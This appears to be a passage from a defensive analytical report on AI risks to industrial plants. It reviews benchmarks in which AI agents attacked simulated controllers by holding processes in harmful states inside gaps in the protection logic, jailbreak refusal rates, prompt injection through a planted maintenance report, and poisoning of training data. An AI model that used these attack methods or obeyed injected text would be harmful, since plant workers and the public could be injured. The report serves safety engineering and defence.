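In the single tank, the harmful range began slightly below the level at which the protection acted. The heated process had a similar gap. In the mixing tank, the controller drained the liquid when the level got too high but did not adjust the heater, so the protection corrected only one of the two measurements. In the four linked tanks, the protection responded when an upper tank became extremely full, but the agents' goal was an uneven combination of levels that did not require any tank to be that full.

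PLCBench doesn't show that every successful agent stayed inside these gaps. An agent could also alter a sensor value stored in the controller, in which case the protection would have relied on false data. Either way, the protection failed without being switched off.

Designers understandably leave such gaps because a stuck valve usually drives a process to an extreme, where the protection catches it. A stuck valve rarely holds the process just short of the limit, or keeps one measurement high and another moderate, for long enough to do harm, but an attacker can do both deliberately.

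The gap in the heated vessel's safeguards might involve the combination of pressure and temperature. Steel weakens as it gets hotter, so a vessel can be safe at high pressure when cool and at high temperature when the pressure is low, but unsafe when both are high. If the pressure and temperature alarms are each set only for their own extreme, both could fail to sound. A better safeguard would lower the permitted pressure as the temperature rises, or the engineers could choose a vessel that withstands the highest pressure at the highest temperature.

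Covering more combinations adds shutdown conditions, and each one makes a needless shutdown more likely. It also complicates the logic, which gives engineers more chances to make specification errors, already the largest category in HSE's study of control-system incidents. It seems sensible to start with the combinations that could injure someone and leave out those that would only spoil a batch.

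Zhou and colleagues also suggest that operators limit who can reach the services used to program controllers, and that controllers reject changes that make no sense in the current state of the process. They did not test any of the defences they suggested, so nobody yet knows how many of the 75 successes these would have prevented.

### What PLCBench left out

The simulated processes in PLCBench had no separate safety system. Their protection ran in the same controller that the agents were attacking and used values the agents could reach. PLCBench therefore tests the second premise thoroughly but barely tests the third. Its setup most closely resembles plants like the American ones that Iranian-linked intruders attacked in 2026, where the exposed controllers contained the shutdown and alarm logic.

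The heated vessel shows how much this matters. Suppose an agent as successful as GPT 5.5 reaches the vessel's controller and tries to burst the vessel with too much steam. If the operator does nothing, and the safety system and the relief valve are both out of its reach, the chance of success is roughly:

0.79 (agent sustains the overheating) × 0.01 (safety system) × 0.01 (relief valve) = 0.00008

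If an agent's chance of success in a simulated tank is 0.79 without safeguards, adding two independent safeguards that each miss 1% of attacks reduces it to about one in 13,000. If the agent instead aims for a dangerous combination that neither safeguard detects, the chance returns to 0.79. The simulated success rate won't carry over exactly to a real vessel, but the comparison between the two cases doesn't depend on it. Independent safeguards can protect a plant against a very capable agent, provided they respond to the danger the agent chooses.

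No operators took part either. At the second Polish heating plant, operators kept the outage short by reacting quickly, and an operator who saw a tank filling for no reason might also limit the harm. In PLCBench, 40 of the 115 runs that held an abnormal state for five seconds never held the full harmful state for thirty, so some attacks cause visible trouble before they succeed, if they succeed at all. This suggests that operators might have some time to respond, but PLCBench did not measure how much.

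The simulation also didn't model damage to equipment. Thirty seconds in a harmful state might ruin one real machine and leave another unharmed. The agents started with access to the controller, so the results don't account for attackers who would have failed to gain it.

Perhaps the most important help the researchers gave each agent was telling it which state of the process to produce. Working out which state would do the most damage is a large part of the expertise that real attackers often lack. PLCBench shows that agents can find a way to produce a specified state, but it is much less informative about whether a model could work out which state to target.

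### Electrical substations

A digital substation switches and protects part of the power grid using networked devices, including protection relays like those that attackers disabled in Poland. *CritBench* (Keppler, Gstür and Hagenmeyer, 2026) tested five models on 81 tasks based on these substations. The agent read configuration files in 30 tasks, analysed recorded network traffic in another 30, and interacted with a running simulated device in the remaining 21.

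The best model, GPT-5.1, scored 86.4 per cent overall, and the smallest, GPT-5 nano, scored 43.3 per cent. All five models were good at reading files and working out a substation's layout from them, but much weaker at changing a live device. They often confused values that a device only reports with values that someone can set, and they had low success rates on the most harmful changes, such as interfering with a relay's protection.

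Much of this weakness came from a lack of suitable tools. Keppler and colleagues built tools for the substation's specialised communications and compared agents with and without them. The tools raised the average score from 58.1 to 77.8 per cent. On the live tasks, GPT-5.1 rose from 60.1 to 98.1 per cent and the open-weight model Qwen3.5 from 25.5 to 82.4 per cent. The models evidently already knew a good deal about substations but had trouble applying it without the tools.

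This matches PLCBench's finding about what slows an agent down. The obstacle seems even less likely to last, because a tool only has to be written once and can then spread, as ARTEX did among people attacking office networks. CritBench also tested older models than PLCBench did, so current models would probably do better even without the tools.

CritBench comes closer to testing the third premise than PLCBench does, because some of its tasks target protection systems directly. But it scores a task by whether a value in the simulated device changed, and it doesn't simulate how the grid would respond. A relay with altered settings is dangerous only if a fault then occurs, and a substation may have a second relay covering the same line. A high score therefore means that an agent can interfere with one safeguard, but not that it can cause an accident.

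### A test with moving equipment

Booz Allen, an American consulting firm, went further by testing AI models on physical equipment in an isolated industrial laboratory. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) reports that the models met every objective in eight scenarios, adapted when something blocked them and moved equipment within minutes. In one case, they got from a compromised machine at the edge of the network to the industrial control network in just over 16 minutes.

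Zero Energy ends in the office network and PLCBench starts at the controller, but the agents in this experiment crossed from one to the other. However, the experiment had only eight scenarios, and a laboratory that a company builds for its own demonstration may be easier to get through than a plant with a well-run buffer zone. Moving a piece of equipment is also closer to changing a relevant value in PLCBench than to keeping a process in a dangerous state. Nearly half of the PLCBench runs that changed a relevant value never reached the full harmful state.

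The result suggests that an agent that can find its way around an unfamiliar network in minutes may be able to stop or move something in a plant without much of the preparation that took Stuxnet's developers years. It might still need that preparation to do lasting damage.

### Safeguards on public models

AISI ran its Zero Energy tests without cyber safeguards to find out what the models could do. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (AISI, 2026) states that the results do not reflect performance with the safeguards active, as they are for the public. The results are still relevant to the public because safeguards limit what a model will do for a user but don't remove the underlying ability. Anyone who steals the model or gets around its refusals can use that ability.

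OpenAI has rated GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" in cyber security, and AISI said that its results support that rating for both Astra models. Under OpenAI's rules, a model reaches this level if it can either plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from only a high-level goal, or find and exploit unknown weaknesses of every severity in many hardened critical systems without human help.

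OpenAI's main published measure of its safeguards is how often its models refuse jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get a model to do something it would normally refuse. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 per cent. The share that got through therefore fell by almost four-fifths.

A refusal rate is easy to misread, because a prompt that works once may keep working, and a person can disguise an attack as a series of harmless questions. Calculations that treat each attempt as independent are therefore unrealistic, and they can make the same safeguard look weak or very strong. If each jailbreak had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of working, an attacker who tried eight of them would succeed at least once about half the time. But an intrusion takes many requests, and if the model independently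 refused 91.5 per cent of those, fewer than one attacker in a thousand would get even three in a row accepted.

OpenAI says it can make GPT-6 Astra more cautious for users it has flagged as potentially high risk, so that the model also refuses requests that could help either an attacker or a defender. In addition to refusing requests, the company monitors these users across several conversations, which should help against attackers who split their work into innocent-looking pieces. Honest security engineers whom the system flags by mistake lose help with finding weaknesses in their own plants.

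Safeguards of this kind probably stop many casual attackers. They did not stop the attacker in Monterrey, who got two commercial models to do most of the work, although those were earlier models. The agents in PLCBench could also refuse, but in 75 runs they held a process in a harmful state. A model may be more likely to treat a task as legitimate in an isolated laboratory than at a real waterworks, so those runs don't show how often the same models would help a criminal.

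The larger problem for a plant is that attackers can choose which model to use. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers, where no provider can monitor their use or tighten the limits. Qwen3.5, an open-weight model, scored 76.6 per cent in CritBench, compared with 86.4 per cent for GPT-5.1. Attackers who are blocked from using the best model can therefore switch to a somewhat weaker one.

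Refusals would not qualify as one of the vessel's layers of protection under Frederickson's conditions, even though an 8.5 per cent failure rate is close to the 0.1 probability of failure that engineers allow for an operator responding to an alarm. The plant can't test refusals, they don't target a particular accident, and an attacker can avoid them by switching to another model.

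## AI installed inside the operation

An outside attacker may have to get through an office network, a buffer zone and a login page before reaching a controller. A plant's own AI may already be past these barriers, because engineers have given it a connection, an account and permission to use both. The risk then doesn't depend on the first premise, that AI can help an attacker reach control equipment. An intruder who can influence the AI can act through it, and the AI can also do harm by making a mistake on its own.

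The intruder may only have to alter something the AI reads, such as a supplier's document or an office database, rather than enter the control network. The plant probably protects these sources less carefully than its controllers. In Network World's *AI will likely shut down critical infrastructure on its own* (2026), Bob Wilson of the Info-Tech Research Group suggests managing such an AI as a possible "accidental insider threat", like a trusted employee who could make a serious mistake.

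### Where plants use AI

In December 2025, CISA and ASD's ACSC published guidance with seven other agencies on using AI in operational technology. It sorts the uses by level of the Purdue model:

| Level | Typical use of AI | In the vessel example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, but the sensors supply data for training | Temperature and pressure readings |
| 1 | Small models inside controllers detect anomalies, balance loads or maintain a safe state | A model notices that the steam valve responds slowly |
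| 2 | Models look for early signs of trouble and alert operators | A warning that the steam jacket is heating unevenly |
| 3 | Models predict maintenance needs and advise operators | A recommended steam setting, or a date for servicing the valve |
| 4 and 5 | Language models and AI agents handle business processes and analyse exported plant data | A draft production plan |

Most AI at levels 0 to 3 makes predictions from numbers. *Downsides of Smartness Across Edge-Cloud Continuum in Modern Industry* (Chigullapally, Vittala and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that learned from three years of readings from an industrial press, including oil level, pressure and temperature, and could predict breakdowns up to a month ahead. Other products assist the operator directly. Chemical Online's *ControlRooms Unveils First Agentic Troubleshooting System For Chemical & Energy Operations* announces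 AI agents that look for unusual patterns across thousands of instruments before conventional alarms sound. Researchers have also studied AI that responds to intruders. *Turn it off and on again, but for critical infrastructure* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a program that decides whether to reboot a live process.

A few plants let AI run equipment. Yokogawa (2023), a Japanese maker of control systems, announced that an ENEOS Materials chemical plant had formally adopted Yokogawa's AI after it had controlled a distillation column for almost a year. Yokogawa (2025) reported in October that several such programs were directly controlling the removal of acid gas at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. Yokogawa calls these programs agents, but they are not language models. Engineers train them by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries different actions and gradually favours those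 that score well. More plants may follow, since Hydrocarbon Processing's *Honeywell introduces Experion Cognition to deliver autonomous control room operations* (2026) describes a product for the petrochemical company Borouge International.

Some owners may acquire AI unintentionally. The nine agencies note that some industrial devices now come with AI built in and may need an internet connection to use it. That connection could reopen a route into the plant that the owner had worked to close.

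### How harm grows with authority

An AI that only reads data can still weaken a safeguard, even though it cannot heat the vessel. Suppose a maintenance model wrongly rates the safety system's steam valve as excellent, so the plant tests it every three years instead of every year. That triples the valve's average probability of failure on demand (PFD), from 0.01 to 0.03, and the vessel bursts about three times as often.

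An AI that sets the steam can cause the dangerous condition itself. Suppose it does so once in ten years, as often as the conventional controller fails. The result depends on what else the AI can influence:

| What the AI can influence | Calculation | The vessel bursts |
|---|---|---|
| The steam valve only | 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 | Once in 1 million years |
| The steam valve and the operator's response to the alarm | 0.1 × 1 × 0.01 × 0.01 | Once in 100,000 years |
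| The steam valve, the operator's response and the safety system | 0.1 × 1 × 1 × 0.01 | Once in 1,000 years |

An AI that controls only the steam valve is no more dangerous than the conventional controller it replaces. The risk grows if it also explains alarms to the operator, and grows much more if it can change the safety system. A plant that buys one AI product to do several jobs may therefore lose more protection than a plant that buys a separate product for each.

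The assumed failure rate of once in ten years is generous, because AI controllers haven't been running long enough for anyone to confirm it. A controller that had run for four years without a dangerous failure could still plausibly have a true rate as high as one every sixteen months. Simulation can only partly make up for this short record. Fadhili's programs learned on a simulator first, according to Industry EMEA's *Aramco and Yokogawa Commission Autonomous AI Control Agents*, but Chigullapally and colleagues warn that no simulation matches reality perfectly.

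Sanchit Vir Gogia of Greyhound Research told Network World that an AI becomes part of the control system as soon as it influences a physical process, even indirectly. If he is right, the maintenance model should get a safety review too.

### Weaknesses peculiar to AI

A conventional controller follows rules that an engineer wrote and can read, but a learned model gets its behaviour from training data, so an attacker can change that behaviour without touching the program. If someone adds false records that show high pressure as routine, the model may learn to treat high pressure as normal. False readings from a live sensor have a similar effect, but they would also affect a conventional controller. Corrupted training data is harder to find because every sensor and line of code can be working correctly.

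Language models are also vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text the model will read. David C, a technical director at NCSC, explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* why there may never be a complete fix. Programmers largely ended a similar attack on websites by making databases keep commands separate from data. A language model has no such separation, because it only predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far. On the heated vessel, a hidden line in a maintenance report could lead an AI assistant to describe a genuine high-pressure reading as a sensor fault.

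David C advises designers to assume that prompt injection will sometimes succeed, and to use non-AI safeguards to limit what the system can do. If an assistant can change the steam setting, designers should plan for the worst that an attacker with direct access to that setting could do. One simple rule is that while a model is reading someone's text, it should have no more access than that person would. An assistant reading a supplier's manual could then answer questions about the vessel but not adjust it.

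Even without an attacker, a model can drift, becoming less accurate as the plant changes, for example when a new raw material arrives or pipes slowly clog. Matt Morris of Ghostline Strategies worries that an AI monitoring a pressure valve may treat a slow change as background noise. Suppose the pressure in the vessel rises by 1 per cent a week, and the model compares each week only with the one before. Each comparison shows a rise of just 1 per cent, but after a year the pressure is 68 per cent higher. A conventional alarm avoids this problem because its limit is fixed, which is a good reason to keep it when an AI monitor is installed.

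An AI that raises too many alarms can be as harmful as one that raises too few. Suppose a model checks the vessel every minute and wrongly reports danger in one check out of a thousand. It would produce about 525 false alarms a year, or more than 5,000 for each real failure of the steam control. An operator would soon learn to dismiss the alarms, and might dismiss a real one. The agencies therefore tell owners to compare the number of false alarms with how often the real fault occurs. An attacker could also trigger false alarms to hide an attack.

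### Advice that people trust too much

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept an automated system's output and discount evidence against it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with help from an AI. They were less likely to correct its mistakes when doing so took extra effort, or when they had a favourable view of AI.

Training and experience don't seem to remove the habit. In *Beyond Recommendations* (2024), pilots had to choose an airport for a diverted flight, and the AI's recommendation didn't account for heavy traffic at one of them. One of eight pilots without AI overlooked the traffic, compared with six of eight who saw the recommendation. With two other designs of AI support, four of eight and three of eight overlooked it. The groups were tiny, so the size of the effect is very uncertain, but the participants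 were professionals making a familiar kind of decision.

Distrust doesn't reliably protect people either. *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do* (2025) gave people security tasks and a chatbot that offered bad advice, such as turning off a screen lock. Participants completed 16 of 30 tasks by following the bad advice, some after rating their trust in the chatbot as very low. An on-screen warning to operators that the AI can make mistakes is therefore unlikely to be enough.

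### The December 2025 guidance

The nine agencies come from the United States, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Their guidance is voluntary. They also acknowledge that international technical standards for AI were mostly written for office systems, so a plant has few detailed rules to follow.

The agencies' firmest advice is that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology. They warn that AI may not be reliable enough for critical decisions and that language models can invent plausible but false information. For the heated vessel, the safety system, not a language model, should decide whether to shut off the steam.

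An owner can follow this advice literally and still defeat its purpose. A model that labels a pressure alarm as false for the operator, or that postpones a proof test, hasn't formally made a safety decision, but it may have determined the outcome. The boundary is also unclear for other kinds of AI, since the agencies list maintaining a known safe state as a use of small predictive models in controllers. An owner could clarify it by asking whether any layer in the risk calculation would perform worse if the AI were wrong.

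The agencies also prefer that plants send data out to the AI instead of giving it access to the control network. The vessel's historian would copy the readings to a server outside that network, and the AI would work on the copy. Even if an attacker took complete control of the AI, they could not use it to move the steam valve, because it would have no connection to the valve. This is probably the strongest of the measures, because it does not rely on the AI behaving safely or on anyone judging the AI correctly.

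Pushing data out does not stop the AI's advice from coming back through people, who may act on it. The agencies also warn that collecting the exported data in one place could help someone plan a more targeted attack, much as extra process data helped the agents in PLCBench. The measure does not work for an AI that controls equipment directly, because that AI needs inbound access.

### A person who approves

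For AI that does control equipment, the agencies advise limiting what it does without a person involved, because a problem can escalate before operators know about it. Yokogawa had announced the autonomous control at Fadhili five weeks before the guidance came out. The guidance doesn't forbid such systems but recommends points at which a person has to intervene, such as when a reading crosses a safety threshold.

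On the heated vessel, the AI would propose a steam setting and the operator would approve or reject it. If the AI proposes a change every five minutes, the operator has 96 decisions to make in an eight-hour shift. Checking each proposal against the raw readings might take two minutes, which adds up to more than three hours a shift, and the operator has other work. If one proposal in a thousand is dangerous, the operator sees one about every ten shifts. After approving roughly a thousand good ones, most people would be clicking "approve" without much thought.

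Approval that takes two seconds is a weak safeguard, yet the plant's records would look the same as if the operator had checked everything. The risk calculation also can't count the operator as two independent safeguards, one for approving the AI's recommendation and one for responding to the alarm, because someone who has just approved more steam on the AI's recommendation is less likely to believe the alarm that follows. The alarm's PFD of 0.1 therefore no longer applies.

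Several changes could make approval more meaningful. The AI could adjust the steam freely within a narrow band and ask only about larger changes, so the operator would have fewer decisions to consider properly. The band has to be fixed, or a series of small changes could add up to a large one that the operator never approved. Shah (2026), in *5 AI Trends Defining the Future of Process Safety*, recommends keeping reviewers' workloads manageable and showing them the evidence behind each warning. For the vessel, that evidence should include a gauge that the AI does not read.

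Operators could also decide before they see the AI's answer. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* found that people matching photographs of faces did much worse when the AI was wrong. It cites preliminary evidence that getting the AI's answer only as a second opinion reduces the problem. Deciding first would suit a daily decision about whether a valve needs replacing, but it would be much harder to do in the few minutes before a vessel overheats.

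### Falling back to conventional control

The agencies want every process that uses AI to be able to revert to conventional automation or manual control, and they tell owners to set thresholds for the switch. If the AI's output called for an extreme amount of steam, the conventional controller would take over and hold the vessel at its last safe temperature.

A threshold catches extreme output but misses wrong output that looks ordinary. An AI that slowly overheats the vessel may never cross the threshold. The old controller may also read the same temperature sensor as the AI. A false reading would then cause errors in both, and switching between them would not help.

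Some plants may have no conventional automation to return to. Yokogawa says in *"A world's first" is now routine* that its AI at ENEOS Materials controls a facility that had been difficult to automate. The fallback there would presumably be manual operation, but the agencies warn that people who rely heavily on AI can lose the skill of running equipment by hand. In a SANS Institute survey cited by The IT Nerd (2026) in *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure*, only 15 per cent of respondents said their organisations could fully sustain manual operation for more than 48 hours.

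For the vessel, this is less serious than it sounds, because the plant can shut off the steam and wait. A waterworks or a power grid has to keep running, so it needs a fallback that works for days. Regular drills are probably the only way to know whether it does, and each one reduces production somewhat.

### Gartner's forecast

Gartner (2026) predicts that misconfigured AI will shut down national critical infrastructure in a G20 country by 2028. The forecast concerns mistakes, not attacks. Wam Voster, a Gartner analyst, expects the cause to be something like a well-meaning engineer, a faulty update or "a misplaced decimal".

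Gartner's reasoning is that modern models are so opaque that even their developers can't always predict the effect of a small change in settings. Power networks already use AI to balance supply and demand, and a badly configured model could misclassify ordinary demand as instability and cut off whole regions to protect the grid. The public announcement gives no probability, no count of past incidents and no case in which this has happened.

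The mechanism in Gartner's forecast is plausible, but the date is little more than a guess. The forecast is hard to check because "shut down national critical infrastructure" could mean a nationwide blackout or one port closing for a day. The port closure is much more likely. Gartner sells advice on such risks, so some scepticism is warranted, but its recommendations are reasonable. They include testing changes on a simulated copy of the plant, a way to undo changes quickly, and an override that only authorised operators can use.

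An override would do less in Gartner's example than the announcement implies. Automatic equipment can disconnect part of a grid faster than a person can reach a switch, so the operator would mostly use the override to limit the damage and start restoring power. A fixed limit on how much load the AI may disconnect would help sooner.

### Why plants use AI anyway

The most obvious reason to install AI is to save money. According to Industry EMEA, AI control at Fadhili cut the use of steam and of amine, the chemical that absorbs the acid gas, by 10 to 15 per cent, cut power use by 5 per cent, and made the process more stable. The figures come from a supplier's announcement, but even half those savings would be attractive to a large plant. Evonik also reports using AI to save energy and reduce carbon dioxide emissions in its chemical plants.

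AI can also make a plant safer. A model that predicts a part's failure a month ahead gives staff time to replace it before any safeguard has to act. ControlRooms argues that plants are losing knowledge as experienced operators retire, and software that recognises unusual patterns could replace some of that knowledge. Shah describes agents that connect safety reports, inspections and requests for changes, which may reveal a danger that nobody would notice by reading them separately.

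Some experimental evidence suggests that AI helps operators. In *Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025), 92 people, mostly chemical engineering students, ran a simulated formaldehyde plant with different kinds of support. One group had an AI that detected faults early, explained the consequences and listed the steps to take. During the two simpler faults, this group reacted and recovered faster than a group with the same alarms and on-screen procedures but no AI.

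In the hardest fault, an overheating reactor with a flood of alarms, the AI made almost no measurable difference, but ranking the alarms by importance reduced errors. With just over twenty people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit from the AI, and it didn't test what happens when the AI is wrong. Still, a plant worried about emergencies should probably rank its alarms before it buys an AI assistant.

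NSA (2025) summarises the nine agencies' position as using AI only where clear benefits outweigh the risks. For the heated vessel, it is possible to estimate both. Suppose an AI prevents half of all steam control failures, which lowers the risk of a burst from once in a million years to once in two million. Suppose it also causes a dangerous excess of steam of its own once a century. If the operator still responds to the alarm independently, the total is:

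0.0000005 + (0.01 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01) = 0.0000006 per year

That is about once in 1.7 million years, clearly safer than the plant was without AI. If the operator trusts the AI and ignores the alarm whenever the AI is wrong, the total is:

0.0000005 + (0.01 × 1 × 0.01 × 0.01) = 0.0000015 per year

The vessel now bursts about once in 670,000 years, so the plant is more dangerous than before, even though the AI prevents far more faults than it causes.

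## Finding weaknesses by analysing hazards

Engineers can often tell from a plant's drawings that one intruder, or one trusted AI, could defeat two safeguards together. They do this with a hazard analysis, in which a team lists the harms a process could cause, works out what could lead to each one and checks what would stop it. The analysis doesn't touch the running plant and can start before the plant is built. But engineers developed most hazard analysis methods for accidents, and some of the assumptions behind them don't hold for an intruder.

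### Guide words and a dam gate

The hazard and operability study (HAZOP) began at the British chemical company ICI in the 1960s. A team takes one part of a plant at a time and combines each important quantity, such as pressure or flow, with guide words such as "no", "more", "less" and "reverse". This produces deviations such as "more pressure" in the heated vessel. For every plausible deviation, the team writes down the causes, consequences and existing safeguards. The procedure is rather mechanical, but it makes people consider deviations they might never have raised in an open discussion.

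Frempong-Kore, Sahay and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Cyber Risks in Hydropower Systems Through HAZOP and Bow-Tie Analysis*, applied the method to a gate that releases excess water from a reservoir. They first considered only accidental causes and found 18 deviations. They then asked what an intruder could do with two of them. A false low reading of the water level would make the controller keep the gate closed while the reservoir filled. An alarm would normally alert the operator, but an intruder could also suppress the alarms, and could wait for a flood before attacking. Both deviations were already in the table of accidental causes, but they were on separate rows and the table had no way to connect them.

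Examining every pair of deviations would solve this for one gate, since 18 deviations make 153 pairs. But they also make 816 sets of three, and a refinery has far more than 18 deviations. It is more practical to study together only the deviations that someone could cause from the same place, such as one network or one workstation.

The researchers also drew a bow-tie diagram, which has the unwanted event in the middle, its causes on the left, its consequences on the right and the barriers in between. Intrusion detection, checks on incoming data and the operator's alarms looked like separate barriers on the diagram. If all three run on one network, a single break-in could weaken all of them, and the usual bow-tie procedure has no step for checking this.

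The researchers did this analysis on paper, for a representative gate, and worked through only two of the 18 deviations in detail. But attacks on dams do happen. The researchers describe one in April 2025, in which intruders opened the floodgates of a Norwegian dam through a web page with a weak password, releasing about 7.2 million litres in four hours. The river was low, and nobody was hurt. In 2013, an intruder reached the controls of a small dam in New York State but couldn't have moved its gate, because staff had disconnected it for maintenance.

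A quicker method reuses a plant's existing hazard study. The International Society of Automation (ISA, 2016) describes a review in which the team asks, for each accident scenario, whether an intruder could both cause the initial fault and disable every safeguard. The team treats control loops, safety system functions and operators' responses to alarms as hackable, but not mechanical devices such as relief valves. Kenexis, a consultancy, says that a firewall or an especially robust electronic safety system doesn't change the answer.

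As soon as the team finds one safeguard that can't be hacked, it moves on to the next scenario. That rule saves time but seems too lenient. The heated vessel would pass because of its relief valve, even though the valve fails one time in a hundred and would be the only protection left if an intruder disabled everything else. The review also can't find a scenario that the original team left out.

### Unsafe commands

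Nancy Leveson, an American safety researcher, developed systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) for accidents in which no part fails. In software-heavy systems, components can be dangerous in combination even when each does what its designers intended. STPA therefore examines commands instead of broken parts. Leveson and William Young developed STPA-Sec, which extends the method to harm caused deliberately.

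The team first names the losses it cannot accept and the conditions that could lead to them. It then draws the control structure, including the people in it, to show who or what gives each command and what information comes back. For each command, the team asks whether harm could follow from giving it, not giving it, giving it too early or too late, continuing it for too long, or stopping it too soon. Finally, the team looks for ways each harmful case could come about. STPA-Sec adds causes such as falsified readings at this step.

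Sahay, Sepulveda Estay and colleagues (2022), in *A Comparative Risk Analysis on CyberShip System with STPA-Sec, STRIDE and CORAS*, applied hazard analysis to the pump that fills a ship's ballast tanks, which keep the ship balanced. They found 17 unsafe control actions for the command to start the pump. In some of them, the pump and its controller work correctly, but the controller receives a wrong value from the bridge and puts the wrong amount of water in the tank.

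STPA-Sec suits AI that the plant itself has installed. An AI that recommends too much steam because of a misleading maintenance report hasn't broken down, so a list of component failures might not include it. An STPA-Sec diagram includes the AI as another source of commands or advice, and the team has to ask what happens when that advice is wrong.

STPA-Sec is less good at showing how an intruder would get in. The ballast analysis shows what could happen after someone takes over the engine controller, but not which flaw would let them do it. Sahay and colleagues suggest using STRIDE for this, a Microsoft checklist of threats such as impersonation, tampering and denial of service. STRIDE is a systematic way to find these threats, but it doesn't cover physical effects, so it would be a poor choice on its own for a ship or a chemical plant.

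### Starting from the worst outcome

Idaho National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, developed consequence-driven, cyber-informed engineering (CCE) for organisations that run essential services. CCE is based on the laboratory's assumption that a network targeted by a skilled and determined attacker "can and will be penetrated".

*CCE Phase 1* (Freeman, Johnson and St. Michel, 2020) describes the four phases of consequence-driven, cyber-informed engineering (CCE). In the first, the team lists events that would stop the organisation from doing its job and discards any that a cyberattack could not cause. The team assumes that the attacker already has every password, understands the equipment and has enough money. It then scores each remaining event from 0 to 5 on criteria such as injuries, the length of the outage, the cost and whether staff could trust the system again afterwards. Only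 the most severe events go on to the second phase.

In the second phase, the team maps what the process depends on, including anything the plant relies on without checking. In the third, the team works out what an attacker would need to know and reach, to find where defenders could interrupt the attack. In the fourth, it looks for changes to make. Freeman and colleagues call a change a protection if it makes the event impossible to cause by computer alone, and a mitigation if it only helps staff detect, respond to or recover from the attack.

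Their example of a protection is a float switch inside a tank that a computer-controlled pump could overfill. The switch physically disconnects the pump's power when the liquid gets too high, so the pump will not run, no matter what command an intruder sends.

The laboratory has since turned the same ideas into twelve principles of cyber-informed engineering, which engineers can add to methods they already use. In *Adapting Traditional Hazards Analysis Methods to Address Cyber Risks*, Wright, Everett and colleagues (2025) recommend giving "no or low credit" to any safeguard an attacker could reach, however reliable it has been. They also recommend keeping a scenario on the list even if it looks extremely unlikely to happen by chance.

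### A design review of the heated vessel

In a consequence-driven review of the heated vessel, the harm is a rupture that injures people nearby. The team assumes an intruder controls the steam, then asks what each safeguard depends on. Suppose engineers at this plant use one workstation to program both the ordinary controller and the safety system.

| Safeguard | What it depends on | Could one intrusion disable it along with another? |
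|---|---|---|
| Alarm and operator | The plant network and the operator's screen | Yes, along with the safety system |
| Safety system | Its own sensors and logic, but a shared workstation | Yes, along with the alarm |
| Relief valve | A spring, a clear outlet and a yearly test | Not directly |

The first two safeguards therefore count as one. *HVA_CPS proposal* calls this kind of weakness a "hazardous vulnerability", meaning one that lets an attacker both create a demand on the protection system and prevent the system from meeting it.

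The relief valve should be re-examined too, because its good record depends on a yearly test that a maintenance database probably schedules. Someone who changed the test date could leave a plugged valve in place for years. A dated metal tag on the valve, which an inspector reads in person, would be an inexpensive check.

The team could give the safety system its own workstation. That would help a lot, but Freeman and colleagues would call it a mitigation, because a technician might reconnect the two systems in a few years to save time. A protection would be a hard-wired trip, in which a pressure switch cuts the power to the safety system's steam valve without passing through any programmable device. The valve closes when it loses power, so an intruder who had rewritten the safety system's logic could not hold it open. If the trip fails one time in a hundred, it makes a burst caused by an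 intruder a hundred times less likely.

The trip adds much less protection against rust, because it uses the same valve as the safety system, and both fail if that valve has stuck open. A separate valve would solve this but cost more, so the team would have to decide whether the plant needs one. The team should also add the trip to the plant's proof tests and its list of temporary overrides, since a technician can bypass a pressure switch with a short piece of wire.

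Other harms may remain. An intruder who can't burst the vessel might still force the relief valve open and release flammable vapour, so the outlet has to lead somewhere safe. The pressure switch also wouldn't detect a dangerous combination of moderate pressure and high temperature, like those that agents exploited in PLCBench. Freeman and colleagues warn that any change can introduce new risks, so the team should repeat the whole review with the trip in place.

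### What each method found and missed

*Empirical studies of methods for safety and security co-analysis of autonomous boat* (Torkildson, Li and colleagues, 2018) compared three methods on ReVolt, a three-metre model of a planned autonomous ship. The methods were STPA with STPA-Sec, FMVEA and CHASSIS. In FMVEA, analysts go through the components and work out how each could fail or be misused. In CHASSIS, they start from how people use the system and draw diagrams of what could go wrong.

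FMVEA mostly found problems with single components, such as a jammed wireless link. STPA-Sec also found problems between components, such as a command to change speed that arrives too late because of the jamming, but it could miss weaknesses that don't affect a command, such as poor encryption of stored data. CHASSIS was good at finding dangerous sequences, such as an operator starting work before completing the safety checks.

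FMVEA took at least 55 hours and each of the others at least 82. Drawing the control structure for STPA alone took 30 hours. However, the team used FMVEA first and CHASSIS last, and knew the boat better each time, so the later methods may look better or faster than they are.

Other comparisons also favour the systems-theoretic approach. In *A controlled experiment for the empirical evaluation of safety analysis techniques* (2016), 21 students analysed software, and STPA was more effective than two older methods but slower. That experiment covered only accidents. *Data-Flow-Based Extension of the System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec)* (2020) cites a comparison by Wei and Madnick in which STPA-Sec revealed more hazards than CHASSIS.

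Wright and colleagues checked six methods against their laboratory's twelve principles. STPA covered seven, while HAZOP and layer of protection analysis covered five each. None of the six covered supplier security or organisational culture. The comparison is useful for finding gaps in what the methods cover, but it doesn't measure how well anyone performs them. The laboratory was also comparing other people's methods with its own principles.

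| Method | Good at finding | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| HAZOP | Unusual deviations in each quantity | Several deviations that one intruder causes together |
| Bow-tie diagram | How barriers stand between causes and harm | Barriers that share a network |
| STPA-Sec | Harmful commands from parts that work correctly | How an intruder gets in, and data theft |
| STRIDE | Threats to each component | Physical consequences |
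| Consequence-driven engineering | Severe events that a physical change can rule out | Events below the team's threshold |

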